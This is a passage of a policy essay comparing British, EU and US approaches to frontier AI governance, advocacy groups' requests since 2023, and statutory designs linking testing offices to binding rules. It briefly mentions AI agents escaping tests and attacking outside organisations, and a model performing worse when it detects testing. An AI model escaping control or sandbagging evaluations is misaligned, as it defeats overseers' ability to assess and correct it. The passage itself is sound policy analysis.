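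In Britain, expertise was at first a reason to postpone rules. Sunak presented the institute as an alternative to early legislation. Labour then treated it as an office that could carry out a future law, and planned a short bill that would have sent models there for testing. Having the institute in place made that law easier to design, but did not give ministers enough reason to risk a quarrel with Washington.

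The demand for rules grew much stronger after AI agents began attacking outside organisations. The MPs cite both those incidents and the institute's reputation as reasons to act. It probably helps that Britain already has people who could use an inspection power as soon as Parliament granted one. But the institute had been testing models for more than two years by then, and its findings alone had not produced a bill.

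Europe's rules brought some money and staff, though too little and rather late. The fixed enforcement date gave the Commission a reason to expand the office in the summer of 2026, and gave critics a way to measure how far behind the office was. In September, The New York Times found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, several civil society groups asked European leaders to give the EU the ability to check companies' claims about things such as computing power and test results. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. Without its own testers, the office can more easily punish a company for refusing to answer a question than check whether an answer is true.

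Neither order was quick. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and its power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The assumption in the worked comparison that an early rule always comes in time now looks optimistic for a law this large. It looks more reasonable for SB 53, which took effect about a year after it was introduced but requires far less. The British institute was useful much sooner, but three years after it opened, the later rule that would justify the capacity-first strategy is still only a clause in a bill. If the danger is three to six years away, as assumed in the argument for early rules, the EU and Britain have each used up a large part of that time.

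### Rules with nobody to apply them

The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, but national authorities must enforce most of the Act's other rules. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint them. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact, according to European Parliament research. Companies in the other 19 had legal duties but might not have known who would check their compliance. The missing authorities were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so a shortage of capacity helped weaken the rules.

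The problem is worse in poorer countries. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) discusses several, although its main examples are national policies and strategies, not statutes. Rwanda approved an AI policy in 2023 that would cost $76.5 million over five years. By the end of that year it had found $1.2 million, less than 2% of the total. Its promised Responsible AI Office has not opened. Bangladesh's policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, but Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants there, expect its data authority to start with about a dozen officials, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. They argue that such policies are themselves harmful, because people believe they have protections that nobody can provide.

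### Why two cases cannot settle it

Britain and the EU differ in many ways besides the order in which they acted. A British government with a large majority can pass a bill in months, while an EU law needs the agreement of the Parliament and a majority of national governments. The European Commission has decades of experience in fining large companies. Britain left the EU partly to make its own rules, and has been especially anxious to stay on good terms with the United States. London has many AI researchers and Google DeepMind's headquarters, which makes hiring easier for a government office there. Any of these differences could explain why Britain had the experts and the EU had the law.

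The institute may not have delayed legislation. Sunak was reluctant to regulate AI before it opened, and might have waited just as long without it. Labour wanted a law even though the institute already existed, and reportedly held back because of Donald Trump, who would have been president with or without the institute. In the EU, a larger AI office in 2024 would still have had to wait until August 2026 for its powers, because the Act fixed that date, but it could have had its evaluators ready by then.

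## What have advocacy groups asked for since 2023?

Britain and the EU each decided whether to start with government capacity or binding rules largely for domestic reasons. Advocacy groups in the United States left a good record of their own choices in model bills, joint letters and legislative analyses that name a bill's sponsors. Most of the larger groups have asked for both capacity and rules, sometimes in the same document. Signing a letter takes little effort, so the bills a group drafted and the campaigns it paid for are better evidence of its priorities.

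### 2023: a pause and a licensing regime

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

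The letter also contained a list of requests that drew much less attention: new regulatory authorities for AI, government tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned the list into seven recommendations. One was a national AI agency based on a plan by the economist Anton Korinek. The agency would decide which systems it supervised, require impact assessments, act on the risks it found and publish general lessons. Another was a rule that developers must complete a full risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power. To enforce this, chips would carry software that alerted regulators to unauthorised training runs. The institute saw no need to put the agency or the rule first, since the agency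 would administer the rules.

Licensing soon became the Future of Life Institute's main request. In May, after the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, the institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) proposed national licensing that would require developers to prove a system was fit to deploy. In October, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth movement that later became Encode AI, wrote to eight members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, who would later sponsor a bill for a US centre without licensing powers. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), backed a tiered regime like one that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A new federal body, similar to the agency that oversees car safety, would administer it.

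Licensing was closer to the mainstream in 2023 than it later became. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models that year. Groups that asked for licences believed in them, but they also had two senators and the best-known AI company roughly on their side.

### 2024: rules in Sacramento, an office in Washington

In 2024 the same groups sought binding rules in Sacramento and government capacity in another capital. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three co-sponsors of the state's AI safety bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm), Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Sponsoring a California bill takes months of work, so this was a serious commitment to substantive rules.

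In Washington they asked for money and a statute for the US centre. That April, five organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Federation of American Scientists, led a letter asking Congress to meet NIST's $48 million request for research and standards work, which included the new centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), more than 80 organisations signed, including Encode Justice, the Future of Life Institute, Barnett's employer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Amazon, OpenAI and Palantir.

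Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) then worked with a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, on authorization. Their July letter had more than 45 signatories (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). In October the two organizations led a larger group in asking Congress to "codify and provide the resources for" the centre (Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024).

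The October signers included Google, Meta, Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation. They argued that the centre would protect American leadership, and that without it other countries might write the rules for AI. They did not mention catastrophe, although preventing one was the main purpose of several of the nonprofits that signed. Advocates got a very wide coalition, but its members had backed the centre for reasons that suited industry and had no obligation to support the advocates on binding rules.

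Advocates who feared extinction had been quarrelling with advocates who cared more about present harms such as surveillance and discrimination, but both had reason to support the office, because a regulator of either kind of harm would need staff who understood the technology. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) urged the two camps to work together and put government expertise first in its list of their shared interests. But the list also included independent audits, disclosure requirements, liability, and an incident-tracking system with investigatory powers, which Arnold and Toner expected companies to resist.

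The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, asked for both government capacity and binding rules in one bill. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers. Developers would have needed permits, and the government would have monitored the hardware they used. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) kept most of this but based permits on audits by independent private firms. The group included a cost estimate and offered to help congressional offices adapt any part of the bill.

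It did not expect Congress to pass the bill soon. It mainly planned to have a text ready, explain it to as many offices as possible and wait for a crisis. It closed in 2025, short of money. The crisis it had prepared for arguably came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations.

Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, thought other advocates had made a mistake by working through President Biden's 2023 executive order. He argued that an executive order inherently has only one party's support, and that going around Congress made later laws harder to pass. The order would also have let a company report that its model was dangerous and then release it anyway. The usual reply is that having to report bad test results gives a company a strong reason to improve them. Later events gave more support to Green-Lowe's point about one-party support, since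 the reporting duties ended on the day the other party took power.

### 2025: defending the states

For much of 2025, advocates in Washington were trying to stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House put it into a large budget bill that spring, and it would have made California's and New York's work pointless. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it.

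Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did much of the organising against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* lists a coalition of over 130 advocacy groups, a letter from 260 state legislators, more than 25,000 voter petitions and a press conference of Republican state lawmakers. The legislators were a good choice of messenger in a Republican Congress because, by ARI's count, 130 were Republicans, 129 were Democrats and one was an independent. The coalition talked mostly about children's safety online, musicians' rights over their own voices and consumer protection, and seldom about frontier AI. It chose those subjects because voters already valued the state laws that covered them.

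In the last days before the vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn offered a compromise. The moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted child safety laws and other general laws, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Only states that accepted it could have shared in $500 million for AI infrastructure. The coalition replied that many of these laws dealt specifically with AI, so they burdened it by design and companies could challenge nearly all of them. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

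That margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, said that once Blackburn had left, Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their members before the final vote on the budget. Cruz himself voted for removal. The fight had been close, and supporters of preemption tried again within months through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations against that attempt. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that the attempt failed in December, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for it.

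The coalition had won twice without having to agree on what it wanted. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that focuses on corporate power, said it was easy for everyone to agree on what they opposed but harder to say what they were for. ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, concluded that Congress could not freeze state laws "without a serious replacement". Obernolte and Trahan tried to write one the following year.

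The Senate vote also left states free to pass disclosure laws. Eight days later, California's Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill for frontier developers. Encode AI (2025), a sponsor of the bill, praised its "trust-but-verify" approach and noted that the new provisions drew on the work of experts Governor Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar proposals in other states, including one from a Republican in Michigan.

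In a year, Encode had gone from sponsoring safety requirements to sponsoring disclosure. The governor had rejected the stronger bill and his own experts had recommended the weaker one, but no new research had shown that disclosure worked better. SB 53's sponsors then accepted further cuts. By the California Assembly's account, legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, supported the result.

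### 2026: turning down a larger office

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have given the US centre ten times its current budget and set rules on audits and disclosure, in exchange for blocking state laws on AI development for three years. ARI had spent much of 2024 asking Congress for a permanent, well-funded centre, but it opposed this draft before it was published, running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to reject a ban on state AI laws. Roll Call quoted Carson calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling.

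The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, was less critical of the draft. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised it for being bipartisan and for taking loss of control seriously, but thought it protected people too little to justify blocking state laws. Bullock believed that the overwhelming majority of AI safety groups would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only the three state laws on frontier models. If so, they would have welcomed the larger office but objected to blocking other state laws in exchange for it.

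They also had reason to doubt the value of the new powers, which would have belonged to the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought the legal powers were worth having in place for a time when officials wanted to use them. He worried that groups which dismissed the draft were overlooking the alternative, in which security agencies would go on improvising, as they had when they took Anthropic's models off the market that June. His worry is fair, but the groups' position was also reasonable, because a three-year block would have been certain while the quality of the federal rules depended on officials who might not want to write them.

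On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research. According to Notebookcheck, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode organised the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and their companies later endorsed it.

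The signers asked for governments to have the capacity to slow AI down, which is close to what Barnett means by preserving options. They left open whether anyone should use that capacity, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness let people who disagreed about a slowdown sign the same text. It also means an official could satisfy the request with a modest research grant, since the signers named no office, sum or deadline. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

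Seven weeks later, advocates asked the Senate for much more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote on September 16 that a federal framework must let the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They called these demands the least they would accept. They did not ask for a new office or funding, although someone in government would have to write the standards.

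Five groups signed both this letter and the October 2024 letter for the US centre: ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI and Public Knowledge. None of the AI companies that signed in 2024 signed in 2026. The new signatories included consumer and campaign groups such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. The 2026 signatories based their argument on "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" rather than American leadership, citing the summer's escaped agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. But the legislative context had also changed. Congress was considering a bill for an office in 2024, while the Senate was working on a whole framework in September 2026.

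*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes policy proposals from outside experts, asks for more government capacity rather than binding rules. It accepts the voluntary federal testing scheme but proposes changes to it. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models count as "covered" and decides which models meet it. The memo proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. The memo also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. An administration that dislikes regulation could adopt all of this without a new law.

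At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The most restrictive bill before Congress therefore includes a far bigger office than any that supporters of capacity have proposed. A critic in the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use, which is another example of the problem with early definitions. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

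By then, a ban had public support. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public agreement and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The statement has about 134,000 signatures, according to its website, roughly four times as many as the 2023 pause letter.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

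ControlAI, a campaign group in London, has mostly stuck to one request. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its staff briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures on the risk of extinction from AI. They asked each member to sign a statement that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, and that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security. About one in three signed. By December 2025, the campaign had more than 100 parliamentary supporters, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

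A handful of people got this result mainly by asking for meetings, so campaigning for substantive rules can take few people, at least until someone has to draft them. The statement doesn't specify what the regulation would require or who would enforce it, so legislators could sign it whether they wanted a short testing law or a ban. The government still had no bill a year later. Ministers proposed an inspection power in October 2026, just after AI agents had escaped from tests, so it is hard to tell whether ControlAI's briefings had made Parliament more willing to accept it.

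PauseAI, a volunteer network known for its street protests, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general-purpose models, with an international agency to supervise it. Its most successful British campaign had the more limited aim of getting one company to disclose more about its safety testing. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed PauseAI's letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The signatories asked the company to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and name the outside bodies that had tested its models.

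### What ten groups have asked for

| Group | Capacity | Disclosure and audits | Substantive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | The US centre (2024) | Mandatory audits (2026) | SB 1047 (2024), binding federal standards (2026) |
| Future of Life Institute | National AI agencies (2023), money for NIST (2024) | Mandatory audits (2023, 2026) | Pause and licensing (2023), ban on superintelligence (2025), binding federal standards (2026) |
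| Encode | Licensing body (2023), the US centre (2024), tools for pacing AI (2026) | SB 53 (2025), mandatory audits (2026) | Licensing (2023), SB 1047 (2024), binding federal standards (2026) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The US centre (2024) | Mandatory audits (2026) | Binding federal standards (2026) |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Not a main request | Mandatory audits (2026) | Binding federal standards (2026) |
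| Center for AI Policy (closed) | The US centre (2024), a new regulator (2024, 2025) | Private audits as the basis for permits (2025) | Permits for frontier systems (2024, 2025) |
| ControlAI | Not a main request | Not a main request | Binding rules for the most powerful AI, ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | International agency to supervise a pause | Safety evaluations from Google DeepMind (2025) | Treaty to halt frontier training |
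| Institute for Law & AI | Hiring, testing, the US centre (2026) | Transparency, reporting and audits (2026) | Mostly postponed |
| Federation of American Scientists | Money for NIST and the US centre (2024), outside assessors (2026) | Not a main request | Not a main request |

Only two of the ten organisations in the table, the Institute for Law & AI and the Federation of American Scientists, clearly put capacity ahead of substantive rules. The Institute is a research organisation, and its entries are Winter and Bullock's recommendations. Between 2023 and 2026, five of the other eight organisations asked for rules, for audits, and for funding or a statutory basis for the US centre.

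The table counts a signature the same as a year's work, so the groups look more alike than they are. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did their drafting on SB 1047, so they worked hardest on rules, though Encode later moved to disclosure. ARI led the letters supporting the US centre and much of the defence of state laws. The binding standards of September 2026 are a new priority for ARI, while the Future of Life Institute has wanted something similar since 2023.

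### Lobbying, grants and elections

Public records don't show how much each group spent on capacity and how much on rules. Organisations that lobby Congress report their spending each quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and list the bills they worked on, but they don't break the spending down by bill. The reports also generally leave out advertising and state lobbying, so ARI's Massachusetts campaign and the sponsors' work on SB 53 would hardly appear in them. For scale, OpenAI reported about $1.8 million of federal lobbying in 2024 and Meta about $24 million, across all subjects.

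American tax law gives charities a mild incentive to favour one kind of capacity-building. A charity that uses the standard spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is, and may not take part in elections. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, so a campaign to fund the US centre counts against the limit just as a campaign for a licensing bill does. The limit does not cover commenting on the centre's draft guidance, helping it design a test or training future officials, so a large charity can do as much of that work as it can afford. Groups that want to lobby more usually set up a separate organisation, as the Center for AI Safety did with its action fund.

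Advocacy groups' funding is very unequal. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023. In 2021 the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million, enough to fund the US centre at its present $10 million a year for more than 60 years. The Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money. Green-Lowe estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed because the main obstacle was companies' incentives, not a shortage of studies. Donors who prefer research will tend to produce groups that know a lot about AI policy but have few people to lobby for it.

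Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Carson and a former Republican congressman, Chris Stewart, started a rival network, Public First, with a goal of raising $50 million, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

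The RAISE Act, as Bores first got it through the legislature, would have banned unsafe releases. A legislator who sponsors such a bill now risks facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising, so advocates who ask for one are asking for a bigger favour than they were in 2023. Sponsors of the US centre run little risk of this, because the companies that might pay for the advertising also want the centre.

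### Fellowships that put specialists in government

Private donors can also pay specialists to work in government, which adds capacity without an appropriation from Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to spend a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Fellows can start within months and may stay on as permanent officials.

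*Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them at the Senate Commerce and House Science committees, which were then considering AI bills. Critics of these programmes said that the fellows would steer Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from discrimination and other present harms. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might gain from licensing rules that small rivals couldn't afford to meet. Horizon answered that the host offices chose the fellows and directed their work, and that Horizon itself took no position on policy.

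Horizon's answer addresses whether it controls its fellows but not how it selects them. A programme that picks applicants who worry about advanced AI need not give them any instructions. The critics' alternative was not clearly more independent. A few weeks later, *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to fund another set of congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress pays its staff badly and has few technical experts, so outside funders with an interest in the outcome are likely to fill the gap. Publicly funded posts would avoid this problem, and both camps could accept that argument for building government capacity.

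The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for the AI safety fellowships it announced in October 2026. This suggests that pay and slow hiring hold agencies back more than a lack of interest does. It doesn't show that a government office could recruit the best applicants, since few of them will have built frontier models.

### Theory, opportunity or defence?

If groups chose their requests by theory alone, those requests would stay much the same when the politics changed. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute come closest to this. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has since 2023 wanted developers to prove safety first. These groups can be consistent partly because they ask for signatures and public support more often than for votes on a particular text.

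Political opportunity explains Encode's record better. It asked for licensing when senators were proposing it, for a testing institute when committees had approved one, for disclosure after the governor's experts had recommended it, and for binding standards after a summer of alarming incidents. Encode may have been opportunistic, or it may have sensibly kept a fixed aim while changing its means. The order of its requests is weak evidence of which it thought most valuable. The move to binding standards is the hardest to classify, because the incidents gave advocates both new evidence about the danger and a better chance of being heard.

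Advocacy groups spent much of 2025 defending states' right to regulate AI against a proposed moratorium. The effort produced no law itself, but California and New York could hardly have passed theirs under a moratorium. It probably also made the 2026 bargain, which would have traded that right for a bigger federal office, harder to accept. ARI had recruited 260 state legislators to protect the right only a year earlier, and could not easily have given it up even if it had thought the trade a good one.

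## How can capacity and rules be tied together?

Several advocacy groups have asked for an office and binding rules in the same letter. A statute can contain both and still leave them unconnected, because the office may lose its staff and the law may not require anyone to act on its findings. Legislators have dealt with both problems in fields such as banking and hazardous waste. Some of their methods would suit AI, though most of these also make a bill harder to pass.

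### Protecting the office

| Design | What it blocks | Political cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Abolition by the executive alone | Needs a full act of the legislature | Vacancies, departures, an expiry date |
| Multi-year money or fees | Yearly budget cuts | Budget committees lose control, companies may have to pay | The office's head can decline to collect or spend it |
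| Fixed term for the head | Automatic replacement by a new president | Presidents resist it | The president can usually fire the head anyway |
| Duty to publish | Quiet suppression of findings | Companies fear embarrassment, security agencies fear leaks | Officials publish empty summaries |
| Legal right to information | Refusal by developers | Companies fear for their trade secrets | Nobody has time to read what arrives |
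| Enforcement shared with attorneys general | Deliberate non-enforcement | Companies dislike having fifty possible enforcers and ask for preemption | Few attorneys general have technical staff |

Fees could easily pay for an AI office. If five frontier developers split the cost equally, a $100 million-a-year office would cost each of them $20 million. But fees don't always free an agency from Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, yet Congress still sets that budget every year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has more freedom because it draws money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap. But in February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next instalment, and that July Congress cut the cap by almost half.

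Money that stays available for several years is also much harder for a president to block by letting it expire. A president can withhold a one-year appropriation until its deadline, as President Trump did with about $4 billion of foreign aid in September 2025, after the Supreme Court declined to make him spend it.

Fixed terms protect leaders less than they used to. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the president could fire the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director at will. Members of larger commissions still seemed safer until June 2026, when the court ruled that the president could also fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had already fired a nuclear regulatory commissioner in June 2025, a year before that ruling, when the commissioner had about four years left to serve.

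Congress can still require a president to explain a dismissal, but this is weak protection. The law requires 30 days' notice and reasons before a president removes an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving either. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Naming the deputy as acting head would make it harder for the White House to install a favourite. A strict limit on how long an acting head can serve might backfire, because a president who wanted a weak office could let the limit run out and leave nobody able to sign its orders.

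Congress could keep the testers out of the president's control by putting them in its own Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so these testers could publish results but not give companies orders. Congress could also stop funding them, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

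A duty to publish should specify the document and the deadline, because courts rarely enforce a general duty. The White House's voluntary testing framework had no deadline for publication, and CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on September 10. A better clause might require a public summary of each test within 60 days, with the dangerous details in a classified annex.

State attorneys general already help enforce some federal laws. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, they can sue companies alongside the Federal Trade Commission. The same arrangement for AI would let California enforce a federal testing duty that a president chose not to enforce. It works only if the statute itself sets the duty, because an attorney general can't enforce a standard that a federal agency never wrote.

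### From a test result to an order

Even a well-protected office may produce findings that nobody acts on. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which address this by having the legislature decide in advance what a finding will lead to.

The United States already ties capacity to rules in a weak way. Under the June 2026 executive order, a model's score on hacking tests can trigger only a government request for early access. The threshold is classified, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so outsiders cannot check whether officials applied it correctly.

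A binding version would need more detail. Suppose a statute requires the US centre to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations against 20 simulated company networks. The trigger is six takeovers without human help. A case might then go like this:

1. The developer tells the centre that it has finished training a model and gives the testers access.
2. The testers have 30 days to run the test. The model takes over nine of the 20 networks.
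3. A duty already written into the statute takes effect. The developer must protect the weights to a named security level and may offer the model only to approved users.
4. The developer has ten days to dispute the result. An outside laboratory repeats the test and gets eight takeovers.
5. The centre issues a written order that applies the duty to this model, and the developer can challenge the order in court.
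6. The developer adds safeguards. The order ends when testers trying to misuse the protected model succeed on no more than one network in 20.

The legislature votes only once, before anyone knows which company will cross the threshold. The centre has no discretion over the consequences of a test result, which makes favouritism harder and gives the developer a clear way to end them. Commerce Department officials had neither a settled test nor a proportionate remedy when they restricted Anthropic's models in June.

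Testing capacity affects how fair the rule is. A model with a true success rate of 50% has only about a 2% chance of staying below the trigger of six takeovers in 20 attempts. If the centre could afford only five attempts and set the trigger at two, the same model would avoid the duty about 19% of the time. A less capable model with a 15% success rate would trigger the duty by chance about 7% of the time with 20 attempts and about 16% with five. An underfunded centre would therefore miss dangerous models and restrict harmless ones more often.

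The trigger's threshold will go out of date, so an agency should be able to change it. But a hostile administration could raise the threshold until no model reached it. Congress could guard against this by letting the agency lower the threshold on its own but requiring a new statute to raise it. Companies would object that a threshold set too low by mistake would then be hard to fix. The original statute would also have to give the agency this power explicitly, because in 2024 federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

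A test-based trigger can also miss a model that performs worse when it detects that it is being tested. A second trigger, such as a serious incident, would reduce that risk, but only after something had gone wrong.

### If the office does nothing

A legal deadline for writing rules gives advocates something definite to sue over, but it may not produce the rules on time. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a year or two to write several major rules. The agency missed the dates, an advocacy group sued, and a court supervised a new schedule. The FDA finished the rules in 2015 and 2016. AI developers could train several generations of models in the time the case took.

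Congress used a stronger method in its 1984 law on hazardous waste. The law banned companies from burying untreated waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then. Lawyers call this kind of default a hammer. Companies that might have welcomed delay now needed the agency to finish its work, and the agency issued the last main set of standards by the final deadline in May 1990.

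A default can also favour the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that would make the US centre's tests compulsory before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. An opponent could undo its effect by cutting the number of testers, without repealing it.

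For AI, a hammer might forbid developers to release a model until the office had tested it, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for more testers. But if the office were short of staff because a president was hostile to it, developers might not be able to change that, and Congress would come under pressure to suspend the ban. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the standards were not ready. A milder default would let the developer hire a tester from a list approved in advance. Products could then keep reaching the market, though someone would still have to make sure the testers on the list were trustworthy.

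The earlier worked comparison can be used to roughly estimate a trigger's value. Capacity first scored only 3.6 points, largely because a later rule had to pass and then come in time. A law with a trigger replaces those two steps with one, in which the office runs its test and applies the duty. Suppose a surviving office manages this 80% of the time, and a trigger written today fits the risk 65% of the time. With the same 50% chance that the office survives, such a law is worth 26 points once it passes, so it would need only about a 14% chance of passing to match capacity first. If a good default kept the duty working in half the cases where the office failed, about 8% would be enough. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that advocates can accept a much lower chance of passage in exchange for a trigger.

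### Three proposals that combine both

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Amodei's outline | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A testing programme in the Energy Department | Testing by agencies or organisations they license, evaluators inside companies | Standards from NIST, testing by government and outside experts |
| Disclosure duties | Code, training data and weights on request | Risk assessments, serious incidents | Public disclosure of risks, incident reports |
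| Substantive rules | No release without taking part | A power to block releases and training, limits on speed | No release until an audit confirms that a model meets the standards |

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut), is the only one of the three with legislative text. It would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up its evaluation programme, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department already has some of the staff it would need, because it runs nuclear weapons laboratories whose employees can handle secrets.

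The bill would not require a model to pass the tests before release. A developer whose model did terribly could release it the next day, as long as the company had cooperated. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, which the secretary would have to send to Congress within 360 days and update every year. The plan would recommend standards and licensing requirements, and the programme would also prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Congress would have to pass another law to put any of this into effect. The bill is therefore effectively a capacity measure that gives the government a very strong right to information.

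If the programme were underfunded, the rule would have little effect. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding. A secretary with few testers would request little information, and companies that answered the few requests could go on releasing models. If the secretary never created the programme, courts would have to decide how a company could comply with a rule to take part in it. Because the failure would be the government's, they probably would not ban every new model.

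The bill is also rigid. The secretary could propose a new definition of the models it covers, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The definition of losing control includes any system that operates "beyond the scope intended" by its operators, which would cover a customer-service chatbot that writes a poem. Such a broad definition does little harm while it only guides what testers look for, but it would be a poor trigger for a ban.

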